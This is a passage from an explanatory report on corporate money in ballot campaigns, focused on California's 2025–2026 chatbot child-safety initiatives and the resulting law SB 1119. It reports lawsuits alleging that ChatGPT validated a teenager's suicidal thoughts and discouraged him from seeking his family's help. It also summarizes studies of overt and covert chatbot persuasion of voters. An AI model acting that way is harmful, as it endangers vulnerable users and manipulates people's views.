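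Washington State reached a compromise in March 2022, when legislators passed a law that Uber, Lyft and a Teamsters-affiliated drivers' group all supported. The companies had backed a proposed initiative to keep drivers as contractors. Under the law, drivers stayed contractors but got minimum rates per mile and per minute with a passenger. They also got sick pay and workers' compensation, which Proposition 22 had denied drivers in California. In exchange, the state took over most regulation of ride-hailing from its cities. Seattle kept its existing, higher pay rates, but other cities could no longer do the same. The threat of an initiative probably helped the companies keep drivers as contractors, though the drivers' group also had reasons to want a quick deal.

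Fong doubts that any of these bargains gives drivers enough. He argues that unions risk legitimizing the companies' business model if they accept contractor status, because drivers still have no minimum wage for all their working time. He prefers the approach of British Columbia, which reclassified app workers as employees in 2023. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then unionized and won a contract in April 2026, the first of its kind in North America. The 800,000 drivers whom California's law is meant to cover are still waiting to negotiate a contract.

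## What company money buys in a ballot campaign

Companies are the biggest spenders on ballot measures. Corporations supplied $2.0 billion of the $4.2 billion that went into California ballot measures from 2000 to 2020, about three times as much as either unions or wealthy individuals, according to a primer by Matsusaka (2025). The $200 million campaign for Proposition 22 won, but companies often lose, and researchers have argued for decades about how much difference the money makes.

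### Companies mostly play defense

The best-known study of what company money buys in ballot campaigns is Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), which drew on surveys of interest groups and finance records from 168 campaigns in eight states. It separated economic groups, such as companies and trade associations, from citizen groups, which ordinary people join. Between 1988 and 1992, voters passed 31 percent of the initiatives backed mainly by economic groups and 50 percent of those backed by citizen groups, according to UC San Diego's *Well-Heeled Interest Groups Usually Don't Succeed in Buying Elections* (1999). Economic groups spent about two-thirds of their money trying to defeat measures.

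Gerber's figures for California alone are more lopsided. *How Interest Groups Use the Initiative Process in California*, the Public Policy Institute of California's summary of them, covers 31 initiatives from 1988 to 1990. Economic groups gave $99 million, 78 percent of it to opposing campaigns, while citizen groups gave $33 million, 88 percent to supporting ones. Voters passed 22 percent of the measures that economic groups supported and 60 percent of those citizen groups supported.

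Gerber concluded that companies can block laws by spending money but can rarely get laws passed that way. The evidence for blocking is weaker than it looks, because 58 percent of the measures that economic groups opposed failed, compared with 57 percent of all initiatives and veto referendums in a larger California sample from 1976 to 2004. When citizen groups supported a measure and economic groups opposed it, voters passed it 64 percent of the time. Company opposition may have had more effect than these figures suggest if companies mostly fought the measures that were most likely to pass.

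A much longer record also suggests that initiatives are a poor tool for business. Eyler-Driscoll, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, describes a 2018 working paper in which Matsusaka looked at every state initiative since 1904 and identified 178 that clearly helped or hurt the energy, finance or tobacco industries. Only 19 percent of them would have helped the industry, and only 2 percent would have helped it and passed. The published version, *Is Direct Democracy Good or Bad for Corporations and Unions?* (Matsusaka 2023), adds evidence from the stock market. Shares of companies that had contributed to a campaign rose when an initiative failed and fell when one passed, so investors generally saw initiatives as bad news.

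None of those three industries resembles a popular app. Matsusaka also left out initiatives with ambiguous effects and those that set companies in one industry against each other, as technology measures often do. Companies now seem readier to back measures than they were in the period Gerber studied. Corporations spent 57 percent of their large California contributions from 2000 to 2016 opposing initiatives, compared with the 78 percent Gerber found, though the two studies counted different donors.

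### Why the raw numbers mislead

Most early studies compared spending with results and concluded that spending against a measure works while spending for it has almost no effect. This comparison is misleading because sponsors spend heavily when a measure might fail and can save their money when it is sure to pass.

Campaign spending can look harmful even when it helps, if sponsors spend more on initiatives that are in trouble. Suppose ten popular initiatives would almost certainly pass. Their sponsors spend $1 million each, and nine pass. Sponsors of ten struggling initiatives, only two of which would pass without a serious campaign, spend $10 million each, and five pass. The second group has a lower pass rate, even though the money raised its number of victories from two to five.

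De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2010), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, found that supporters of 34 California initiatives from 1998 to 2004 spent about $250,000 more for each point closer to 50 percent their initiative stood in its first major poll. Opponents' spending hardly depended on the polls. Initiatives usually lose support during a campaign, so opponents can wait to see how far support falls before they spend.

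To measure the effect of spending, the three researchers needed something that influences how much each side spends without directly affecting votes. They chose the stakes for industry, because an initiative worth hundreds of millions of dollars to one industry will attract that industry's money whether or not voters like it. Each researcher separately rated how much industries stood to gain or lose from each of 137 measures, and how few industries would be affected. They used these ratings to predict each side's spending, then tested whether the predicted spending explained the election results.

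At the average level of spending, another $100,000 for a measure raised its chance of passing by about 1.5 percentage points, and another $100,000 against it lowered the chance by about 1.9. These figures are in 1982–84 dollars, so $100,000 is over $300,000 today. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. A conventional analysis of the data, which took spending as given and included measures referred by the legislature, had found no effect from supporters' spending.

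The model also assumes that the effect of spending grows with its square root, so returns diminish. A campaign that has already spent 20 times the average, roughly what Proposition 22's campaign spent after adjusting for inflation, gets less than a quarter as much from its next $100,000 as a campaign that has spent the average.

The method depends on industry's stakes affecting votes only through money, which may not be true. Voters who care about the common good might be less likely to support a measure because it enriches one industry. The study would then underestimate the effect of sponsors' money, since the best-funded sponsors would also face the most resistance of this kind. The results are also less consistent than the main figures suggest. Supporters' money had no clear effect on vote share across all 137 measures, or on whether measures passed in presidential election years. An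 effect on vote share appeared when the researchers included only measures that won between 35 and 65 percent of the vote, but choosing cases by their results is a weak way to test what caused those results.

In one of the study's examples, California businesses backed Proposition 64, a 2004 measure to limit lawsuits over unfair business practices. Support was 21 percent in an early poll, but the measure passed with 59 percent of the vote.

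### Advertising and mail

Other researchers have avoided the problem by looking at who saw a campaign. In *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?*, Stratmann (2006) compared votes on 18 California measures from 2000 to 2004 in counties with different amounts of television advertising. Supporters' advertising worked at least as well as opponents'. De Figueiredo and colleagues object that a county may favor one measure and dislike another for local reasons, and that campaigns may advertise where they expect the best response.

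*Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps* (Aspuru and Navarro, 2023), a preliminary paper, comes closer to a natural experiment. It covers the 50 measures with the most television advertising from 2010 to 2020. Some counties get their television from a city in another state, as a few in eastern California do from Reno, Nevada. Campaigns buy few ads there because most viewers can't vote on the measure, so those counties see fewer ads for reasons unrelated to their politics. The paper compares them with neighboring counties in the same state and finds that running 1,000 more ads than the other side moved the margin between yes and no by about one point. That is half a point of the vote, enough to decide only a close contest.

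The study with the strongest design is a randomized experiment. In 2008 a political committee in Oregon mailed voters its recommendations on statewide measures. Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, measured the effect by randomly choosing which precincts got the mail. The experiment covered about 18 percent of the state's households. The mail moved votes both for and against measures by changing how people voted, not whether they voted. Rogers and Middleton estimate that two initiatives would have passed without the committee's campaign against them. Results from one well-run mail program don't necessarily apply to every campaign, but they rule out the old idea that campaigns never matter.

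In a newer analysis of 448 statewide measures from 2010 to 2024, each additional $1 million in opposition spending was associated with roughly 8 to 10 percent lower odds of passing, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass*. At that rate, a measure with an even chance of passing would drop to about a 48 percent chance. Opponents choose which measures to fight, so the figure helps predict which measures fail but is only a rough guide to why.

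The better studies suggest that money helps both sides and matters most when the vote is close. Well-funded campaigns can still lose. In 2024, supporters of ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, raised $76.7 million to their opponents' $4.5 million, according to Ballotpedia News, but lost statewide votes in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon.

### Two defeats for technology companies

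Uber and Lyft lost a ballot campaign in Austin, Texas, four years before Proposition 22. In December 2015 the city council required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. The companies preferred their own checks, which search records by name, and backed a petition to replace the council's rules. They spent more than $8 million on the campaign for Proposition 1, many times what their opponents had. In May 2016, 56 percent of voters rejected it.

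Both companies stopped service in Austin two days later. They then lobbied the state legislature, which in 2017 passed a law that put ride-hailing under state control, required no fingerprinting and barred cities from regulating it. The companies returned the day the governor signed it. Texas has no statewide initiative or veto referendum, so Austin's voters could not put the law to a vote.

The companies had to persuade voters that a safety rule was a bad idea, and their main argument was a service voters already had. In California they could also point to drivers' benefits and a court order, and they spent about 25 times as much, though on a much larger electorate. The different results fit the research, which suggests that money helps a proposal more when voters are already inclined to accept it. The legislature's reversal fits Matsusaka's view that companies' real advantage lies with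 elected officials, whom they can lobby and fund.

The carmakers' defeat in Massachusetts is harder to blame on a bad proposal, because they were defending the existing rules, the position in which companies are supposed to be strongest. Question 1, on the November 2020 ballot, gave owners and independent repair shops access to the mechanical data that newer cars send wirelessly to their manufacturers. A carmaker that controlled this data could steer owners to its own dealers. The carmakers spent about $26 million and warned in their ads that stalkers could use the data to find people. Parts retailers and repair shops spent nearly as much in support, and the measure won 75 percent of the vote.

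Here the two sides' spending probably canceled out, leaving an easily understood argument about who may fix your car. The carmakers still gained time by suing within weeks. The state didn't begin enforcing the law until June 2023, and a federal judge didn't reject their challenge until February 2025.

Companies did no better in 2026. That November, voters rejected several industry-backed measures with environmental stakes (Rodas and Gross 2026, *Voters Reject Industry-Backed Ballot Measures With Big Environmental Stakes*). They also favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*).

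### Uber against the lawyers

Uber's next California campaign met an opponent that could match it. In October 2025 the company filed a constitutional amendment that would have guaranteed car-crash victims at least 75 percent of what they recovered and limited what they could recover for medical costs. Lawyers usually take these cases for a share of the winnings, often a third.

The effect depended on whose share the medical bills came out of. If a victim wins $1 million and owes $400,000 for treatment, a lawyer charging a one-third fee gets about $333,000 and the victim keeps about $267,000. Uber said the bills would come out of the victim's 75 percent, which would leave the victim $350,000 and the lawyer up to $250,000. The lawyers argued that the bills would have to come out of the other 25 percent, which would leave them nothing. They said that they would stop taking such cases and that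 victims who couldn't pay by the hour would have no lawyer.

The lawyers' trade group, Consumer Attorneys of California, drafted three rival measures within weeks. One would have countered Uber's directly, but it too had to be a constitutional amendment, and the group decided the extra signatures would cost too much to collect, according to The Law Reporters' *Uber's California Ballot Battle Over Legal Fees Sparks a High-Stakes Political War* (2026). The group instead chose a cheaper statute that would have required fingerprint checks for drivers and made ride-hailing companies easier to sue over sexual assaults. Uber already faced more than 3,800 such lawsuits at the time.

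CalMatters (2026) reported that Uber raised about $78 million and the lawyers about $77 million. They had spent over $50 million on television ads by June, according to Politico's *Newsom signs deal to avoid Uber, attorneys ballot fight*. Both measures had enough signatures to qualify. On June 25, the last day for withdrawals, Governor Newsom signed a compromise, SB 623, and both sides dropped their measures.

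| | What the ballot measures proposed | What SB 623 does |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | Victims keep at least 75 percent | No limit on fees |
| Medical costs | Limits in all car-crash cases | Caps on charges by doctors who wait for a settlement to be paid, in ride-hailing cases only |
| Driver checks | Fingerprints | Annual checks and more disqualifying offenses |
| Companies' liability for assaults | Stricter standard | Not in the deal |

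The law applies only to crashes after January 1, 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom blesses Uber ballot measure truce*. It also stops lawyers from recommending doctors they have direct ties to. Uber gave up its main demand, the cap on fees, and the lawyers gave up theirs on liability.

Each side had good reason to avoid a vote. In Gerber's California data, measures that one set of economic groups supported and another opposed passed only 20 percent of the time. Californians had also rejected a limit on lawyers' fees that insurers put on the ballot in 1988, a discouraging precedent for Uber's proposed cap. But a loss would have been very expensive for either side. Spending by both sides led to a stalemate, and legislators settled it with a law that may well be better than either measure. However, car-crash victims and passengers had no vote on the law, and Uber's drivers, who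 must now pass stricter checks, were not part of the bargain.

### What voters know

Money would matter less if voters could tell who a measure serves. Few voters read the text, but the political scientist Arthur Lupia argued in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) that they may not need to. His evidence came from the same 1988 ballot, which had five complicated and partly contradictory insurance measures. Insurers sponsored some, trial lawyers and consumer activists backed others, and the industry spent more than $60 million.

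Lupia asked 339 voters leaving the polls in Los Angeles County what the insurance measures on the ballot contained and which side the insurance industry had taken. Voters who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters, while those who knew neither did not. The only measure to pass was Proposition 103, which cut insurance rates and had the support of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

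The general argument is that voters can rely on a trusted group to read an initiative for them. Matsusaka gives the example of a "Forest Preservation Initiative" that might secretly let timber companies cut more trees. A voter who cares about forests doesn't need to study it, because the Sierra Club's lawyers will, and the voter can follow the club's advice.

Knowing the industry's position may not explain all of the similarity Lupia found, because people who had learned it may have differed from the others in ways the survey missed. The shortcut was also unusually easy to use, since most drivers had an opinion of their insurer and the industry's side was well known. It would have helped less in the contest between Uber and the lawyers, because a voter might have trusted neither. In an analysis described by The Law Reporters, Berkeley Law's Civil Justice Research Initiative concluded that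 voters would probably misread Uber's measure as simply giving victims more money.

Sponsors have a reason to hide their identity if it would lose them votes. In 1994 the tobacco company Philip Morris led the campaign for California's Proposition 188 under the name Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Despite that name, the measure would have replaced stricter local rules with a weaker statewide one. Voters could judge it by its sponsor because health groups spent the campaign telling them who was behind it, and it won only 29 percent of the vote. California now requires ads on ballot measures to name their biggest funders, which makes sponsors easier to identify, but voters still have to notice the name and know what the company wants.

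Endorsements can mislead too. In California, businesses mail out "slate cards" that look like recommendations from a party or community group, and campaigns can pay for a place on them. The law requires an asterisk beside paid entries, but it is easy to miss. In 2020 the consulting firm of the president of California's NAACP, a civil rights organization, received more than $1 million from ballot campaigns whose positions the organization endorsed, including Proposition 22's. She stepped down after the election. The payments don't prove that the endorsements were bought, but they made the endorsements a less reliable guide, because voters who trusted the organization's judgment didn't know that its leader had a financial interest.

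A partner that sincerely supports a ballot measure can help a company more than one it pays for support. In 2026, OpenAI committed $10 million to a chatbot initiative that it backed jointly with a children's advocacy group. The group gave the measure credibility with voters that OpenAI could not.

Endorsements are also unlikely to tell voters how hard a measure would be to enforce. Kousser and McCubbins (2005), in *Social Choice, Crypto-Initiatives and Policy Making by Direct Democracy*, argue that sponsors usually go to the ballot when they want something far from what legislators would pass, since lobbying is cheaper for small changes. Large changes tend to be costly to enforce. Lobbyists and agencies explain these costs to legislators, but voters get few cues about them. This matters for AI rules, which depend heavily on whether a regulator can check what a system does. Voters can hear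 from a trusted group that a chatbot measure protects children and not learn that nobody knows how to verify a user's age reliably.

AI may change how campaigns reach voters who lack such cues. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That would let a campaign with little money do some of what Uber or the carmakers paid for, if voters are willing to talk to its chatbot. Covert persuasion looks much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The participants' opinions moved by about 1 percentage point, compared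 with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. A company that owns a popular chatbot therefore has less to gain from slanting its answers than one might fear. But voters might be easier to sway on an unfamiliar ballot measure, and a single point has decided some votes.

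## The chatbot initiatives of 2025 and 2026

Starting in October 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and lobbies on children's safety, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed rival California initiatives on how chatbots may treat minors, then merged them, all in under twelve weeks. No version reached the ballot. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law on the same subject with OpenAI's support. This resembles the kind of bargain that produced the state's privacy law, except that legislators had passed a stricter chatbot bill before anyone filed an initiative.

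### The vetoed bill

California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Common Sense Media and its allies told legislators that by May 2025 nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. About a third of users reported bad experiences, such as feeling uncomfortable with what the chatbot did.

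Families had also begun to sue chatbot companies. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI after he became attached to one of its characters and died by suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family.

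Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, sponsored by Common Sense Media, was the legislature's strictest response. The final text, in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. These behaviors included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, providing therapy without a professional's supervision, engaging in sexually explicit talk, and flattering the child at the expense of facts or safety. Senators had narrowed the bill in September 2025 by removing whistleblower protections and limits on training AI with children's data. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies still opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

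The dispute was over the words "foreseeably capable" in AB 1064. Suppose a company's safeguards stop its chatbot from encouraging disordered eating in all but a few in a million conversations with teenagers. The company can foresee those few, so AB 1064 would have barred it from offering the chatbot to minors at all. Under a law requiring "reasonable measures", the test would be whether the safeguards were good enough, and the company might well comply. Trade groups argued that no general-purpose chatbot could meet the stricter standard, because ordinary weight-loss advice could harm a user with an undisclosed eating disorder.

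Newsom accepted much of this argument. He vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He promised to work with legislators on another bill the following year.

On the same day, SB 243, a narrower bill by Senator Steve Padilla, became law. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

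### Two rival measures

Nine days after the veto, Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, filed the California Kids AI Safety Act. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), the measure revived AB 1064's approach by barring companies from offering children any chatbot capable of specified harmful behaviors, and it went much further than the bill.

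The state Department of Justice would have sorted AI products for children into four levels of risk, banned those at the highest level, and certified independent auditors to check the rest. The rules would have covered video game characters and voice assistants, which SB 243 exempts. A child harmed by a violation could have claimed either three times the actual damages or $5,000 per violation up to a total of $1 million, whichever was greater. Social media companies would have faced similar claims. The measure would also have banned smartphones and other internet-connected devices during school time, a provision that had little to do with chatbots but might have helped win parents' votes.

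OpenAI responded on December 5 with its own initiative, filed by Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer. The duties in *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) closely follow those in SB 243, including the three-hour reminders and the $1,000 damages. The initiative would have given voters almost no protection beyond what was already due to take effect on January 1.

The measure's main effects would have come from two clauses at the end. One would have let legislators amend the law only by a two-thirds vote of each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. Legislators could strengthen SB 243 by a simple majority. Under OpenAI's measure, strengthening the same rules would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, and companies could have argued in court that a stricter rule didn't further the measure's purposes.

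The other clause named the California Kids AI Safety Act as a conflicting measure, so if both passed, only the one with more yes votes would take effect. Parents worried about chatbots might well have voted for both. If they had, the milder measure would have had a good chance of canceling the stricter one, because fewer opponents would have campaigned against it. Common Sense Media's initiative contained a similar clause, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025), but such clauses mainly help the measure with less opposition.

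OpenAI's text gave a different reason for the initiative. Its opening section said that "opponents of AI" had tried to block SB 243, and that the measure would make sure the law took effect as intended. The two-thirds rule would have protected SB 243 from a later legislature that wanted to weaken it, but there was little immediate danger of that, since the 2025 legislature had just voted for something much stricter. CalMatters reported that critics saw the filing as manipulative and meant to thwart stronger protections.

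### The merger

The two sponsors announced on January 9, 2026 that they had combined their measures as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. "Rather than confuse voters with competing measures, we're working together," Steyer said in the announcement by Common Sense Media (2026). The announcement presented Common Sense Media as the act's author and OpenAI as a supporter.

OpenAI accepted several duties that existing law did not impose. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, assess the risks to children every year, offer parental controls, and pay for independent audits. They would also have been barred from targeting children with advertising or selling children's data without a parent's consent. The rules would have covered most chatbots that hold general conversations with consumers, a wider group than the companion chatbots that SB 243 covers.

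Common Sense Media gave up the ban on chatbots capable of harmful behavior, the school phone rule and the new damages for harmed children. Its announcement still said that companion chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18", but the measure would have let minors use them with safeguards.

Some of those safeguards were narrower than the announcement implied. The filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), required companies to assess only risks of "severe harm", defined as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A company could therefore have left a child's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot out of its assessment. A separate clause addressed dependence and romantic role-play, but only as examples of statements that might lead a child to believe the chatbot was human. A company might have argued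 that a chatbot could play a child's boyfriend without breaking that rule if it kept reminding the child that it was software.

The legal form of the merger also favored OpenAI. The new text was an amendment to OpenAI's existing initiative, and Hiltachk remained the only official sponsor. Only official sponsors can withdraw a measure, so Common Sense Media had exchanged an initiative controlled by its own chief executive for one controlled by a lawyer working with OpenAI.

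The merged measure was a proposed statute, although press coverage disagreed on this. CalMatters reported that it would amend the constitution and needed 874,641 signatures, and Padilla criticized it on that basis. Every operative section of the filing amends or adds to the Business and Professions Code. The official title on the petition, in the California Secretary of State's *Child Safety Requirements For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), describes it as an "Initiative Statute" that needed 546,651 signatures. Padilla's worry about an "unnecessarily high-bar" for later changes was still reasonable, because the merged measure kept the two-thirds rule from OpenAI's first version.

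### Five texts compared

The table sets the two bills beside the three initiatives.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Common Sense Media's initiative | OpenAI's initiative | Merged measure | SB 1119 (now law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | From 2027, users count as children unless the company reasonably determines otherwise | Bans protect everyone under 18 | None; extra duties only for users known to be minors | Companies estimate age, with protective settings if they can't | Signal from the device or app store, or a reasonable estimate; or child protections for all users |
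| Banned behaviors | No chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | No AI product posing "unacceptable risk", including chatbots capable of listed harms | Same limits as SB 243 | Reasonable steps against listed content and manipulation | Reasonable measures against 14 listed behaviors |
| Right to sue | Harmed children | Harmed children, with enhanced damages | Anyone injured, as in SB 243 | Only over SB 243's duties | Harmed children, over the main safeguards |
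| Audits | None | Independent audits, with summaries made public | None | Every year | Every two years, starting by 2029; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general, up to $25,000 a violation | Attorney general's department, $25,000 a violation | Private lawsuits only | Attorney general alone for new duties, up to $1,000 a violation, or $10,000 if willful | Public prosecutors, up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional |
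| Votes to amend | Simple majority | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Simple majority |

The largest differences between SB 1119 and the merged measure are in enforcement. If a chatbot company carelessly left out a required safeguard and 10,000 children were affected, penalties under SB 1119 could reach $50 million, because the law counts each affected child. Under the merged measure, they could have reached $10 million if a court had counted one violation per child, but only $1,000 if it had treated the missing safeguard as a single violation. The merged measure would also have barred families from suing over its new safeguards, although a harmed child could still have brought an individual claim under other state laws.

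SB 1119 is stricter than the merged measure on some points but weaker on others. The merged measure required annual audits of all covered companies, regardless of size. SB 1119 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032, a group that probably includes most specialist companion apps. It also keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which gives companies more room to argue that their product isn't covered than the merged measure did.

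### The critics and the shelved campaign

The merger divided advocates who had wanted much the same rules. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of the watchdog group California Common Cause, and Tech Oversight California sent lawmakers a letter arguing that the measure would shield companies from accountability. LAist reported on the letter, whose signers also feared that the two-thirds rule would block later improvements. Other critics included Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules; Fairplay, which opposes marketing to children; and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

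Common Cause (2026) published a list of objections in February that concentrated on privacy. It argued that the ban on selling children's data applied only to a "business" under the state's privacy law, and that OpenAI was probably exempt as a nonprofit. That claim looks doubtful, because California had by then agreed to let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation. Common Cause had a stronger objection to a provision that let companies share a child's information for "business purposes", which it warned could include using children's conversations to train AI.

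Critics also argued that the rules should be made through legislative hearings rather than by initiative. Their reasons were practical as well as principled. The legislature had already passed AB 1064, so they could hope for a stronger text there than OpenAI would endorse. On the ballot, they could only have accepted the measure or opposed it, and opposing it would have meant asking voters to reject a child-safety law.

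The state cleared the merged measure for signature gathering on February 10, 66 days before the secretary of state's recommended deadline of April 17 for submitting petitions. To meet that deadline, the campaign needed about 8,300 valid signatures a day. At Ballotpedia's 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature, qualifying would have cost about $8.2 million, which OpenAI's $10 million commitment would have covered.

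Even so, news reports in February said that the sponsors had shelved the campaign. In March a coalition of advocates was still demanding that OpenAI withdraw the measure. The demand mattered because the petition remained legally open until August 10. Signatures submitted by then could have put the measure on a later ballot, even if they came too late for November 2026. While the petition stayed open, OpenAI could threaten to revive the campaign if it disliked the legislature's bill.

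### From the initiative to Adam's Law

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks addressed the subject in two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. By late March SB 1119 contained a full set of rules on chatbots and children. It also divided advocates at first. Encode AI supported it in April while the Children's Advocacy Institute, a legal center at the University of San Diego, opposed it, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119*. By July the institute was offering to support the bill if it was amended.

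The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, wrote in its July analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), that both bills "seek to build on the framework proposed in the initiative".

The merged measure required companies to consider "differential risks across age groups and developmental stages" and the "known vulnerabilities of children", and the July version of the bill had the same requirements in almost the same words. The bill's rules on crisis support, parental controls and chatbots that discourage children from taking breaks also followed the initiative closely. AB 1064 and SB 243 had no comparable system of risk assessments and parental controls.

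OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon then negotiated over the details, as Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. A comparison of the July version with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* shows some of the results.

The final law requires audits every two years instead of every year, as the July bill did. The July bill required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. Under the final law, companies must respond only to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and they may either notify the parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. A company must also notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows from a child's conversations with the chatbot that the child has seriously harmed themselves or died. The final law also dropped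 explicit provisions for punitive damages and for researchers' access to audit data.

Legislators made these concessions after June 25, the last day on which a measure could qualify for the November ballot. The timing is only weak evidence for the bargaining model, which predicts some weakening once a threat expires, because companies generally push hardest in a session's last weeks and the initiative had been dormant for months by then. Some changes also went against the companies. The final list of behaviors that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent includes simulating romantic interest in a child, which the committee's July summary didn't mention.

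The enacted version is still demanding. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child's chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next, send push notifications, or be used for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. The merged measure would have left parents to set time limits or turn off memory themselves, which matters because many parents never open the settings.

Forlini reported that Anthropic had negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. The text exempts it from most of the law, but not all. A company that bars children doesn't have to follow the rules on default settings, data and audits, but it must still check users' ages or give everyone a child's protections, and publish a description of how it does so.

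On August 31 the Assembly passed SB 1119 64 to 4, and the Senate gave final approval 39 to 0. Newsom signed it on September 10 as "Adam's Law", after Adam Raine. Most of its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. Ann O'Leary, a policy executive at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "happy to support this bill" and expected it to set the standard for young people's safety with AI.

### How much the threat added

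A law roughly like this was likely even without an initiative. Ballot threats are usually meant to move a reluctant legislature, but this legislature had already voted for AB 1064, which the governor vetoed. In his veto message, he asked for a law that would protect minors without effectively banning their use of chatbots, as Adam's Law does. Its main change from AB 1064, replacing "foreseeably capable" with "reasonable measures", addresses his objection.

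The scale used earlier for the bargaining model shows why no threat was necessary. On that scale, SB 243 might sit at 2, AB 1064 at 7 and Newsom's ideal at 4 (the numbers are only illustrative). Because SB 243 was already law, Newsom would prefer a new bill below 6 to no new bill, but he would not prefer one at 7. Legislators who had learned this from the veto could pass a bill at 5.5 and expect him to sign it. An initiative would have mattered if the result had ended up above 6, because a governor who expected voters to approve a 9 would accept a 7 to avoid it. Nothing in Adam's Law clearly goes beyond what Newsom's message had already invited.

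The lawsuits also came before the initiatives, and they gave OpenAI a particular reason to be seen supporting safeguards. *A Victory for Children*, a statement from Steve Padilla's office, credits this sort of pressure, describing Adam's Law as the result of years of work by lawmakers, families and safety experts, and as building on SB 243 and AB 1064. The statement doesn't mention the initiative, which isn't surprising, since legislators have little reason to share credit with a ballot campaign they had wanted to replace.

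There is better evidence that the initiatives changed OpenAI's position. On December 5 the company offered voters little more than existing law. Five weeks later it backed age estimation, annual audits and new limits on manipulative design. The lawsuits, the veto and Newsom's promise of a new bill all came before December 5, so they can't easily explain the later change. The main new event in those weeks was the negotiation with Common Sense Media, which had a rival measure that OpenAI would otherwise have had to fight.

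This probably overstates how far the company moved, because its December filing may have been an opening bid. A company that planned to settle would have had good reason to start by conceding nothing. The concessions OpenAI made in January were mostly tolerable to it. It accepted families' right to sue over the main new safeguards only in the legislature, after the ballot campaign had stopped. Legislators restored that right after the initiative's own sponsors had bargained it away, whereas in the 2018 privacy deal they had removed most of an initiative's right to sue.

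OpenAI's policy on state laws was also changing more generally. In 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, had signaled support for a federal moratorium on state AI rules, and its president, Greg Brockman, had given tens of millions of dollars to a political committee that opposed such rules. By September 2026, Forlini reported, the company was working with state lawmakers to shape their bills. This shift could explain why OpenAI supported Adam's Law, but the chatbot initiative may have been an early step in the shift. OpenAI could also expect less federal help against state laws on child safety than on other subjects, since the president's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

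OpenAI's own account gives the ballot no special role. The company told Fortune that it joined the talks to explain how its models work and how they differ from social media, and that other companies were "equally involved". Those companies had no initiative of their own, so the ballot can't explain why every company was included, though it may have given OpenAI and Common Sense Media more influence over the first draft.

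The campaign's main contribution was probably its text. Once a leading AI company had endorsed risk assessments, age checks and audits in writing, it was harder for the industry to call those duties unworkable, and legislators could start from them and add what the sponsors had left out. This indirect effect doesn't depend on anyone fearing a vote. Nobody can know what the three authors would have written without the initiative, but they might have included similar provisions, since Common Sense Media had already put audits in its first initiative.

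### What voters thought

The strength of the threat depended on how voters would have judged these measures, and there is little evidence on that. Klaus and colleagues report a Carnegie survey from the summer of 2025 in which about 46 percent of Californians were very or somewhat concerned about family members using AI for social companionship, and 43 percent were not. They concluded that there was no clear mandate in either direction.

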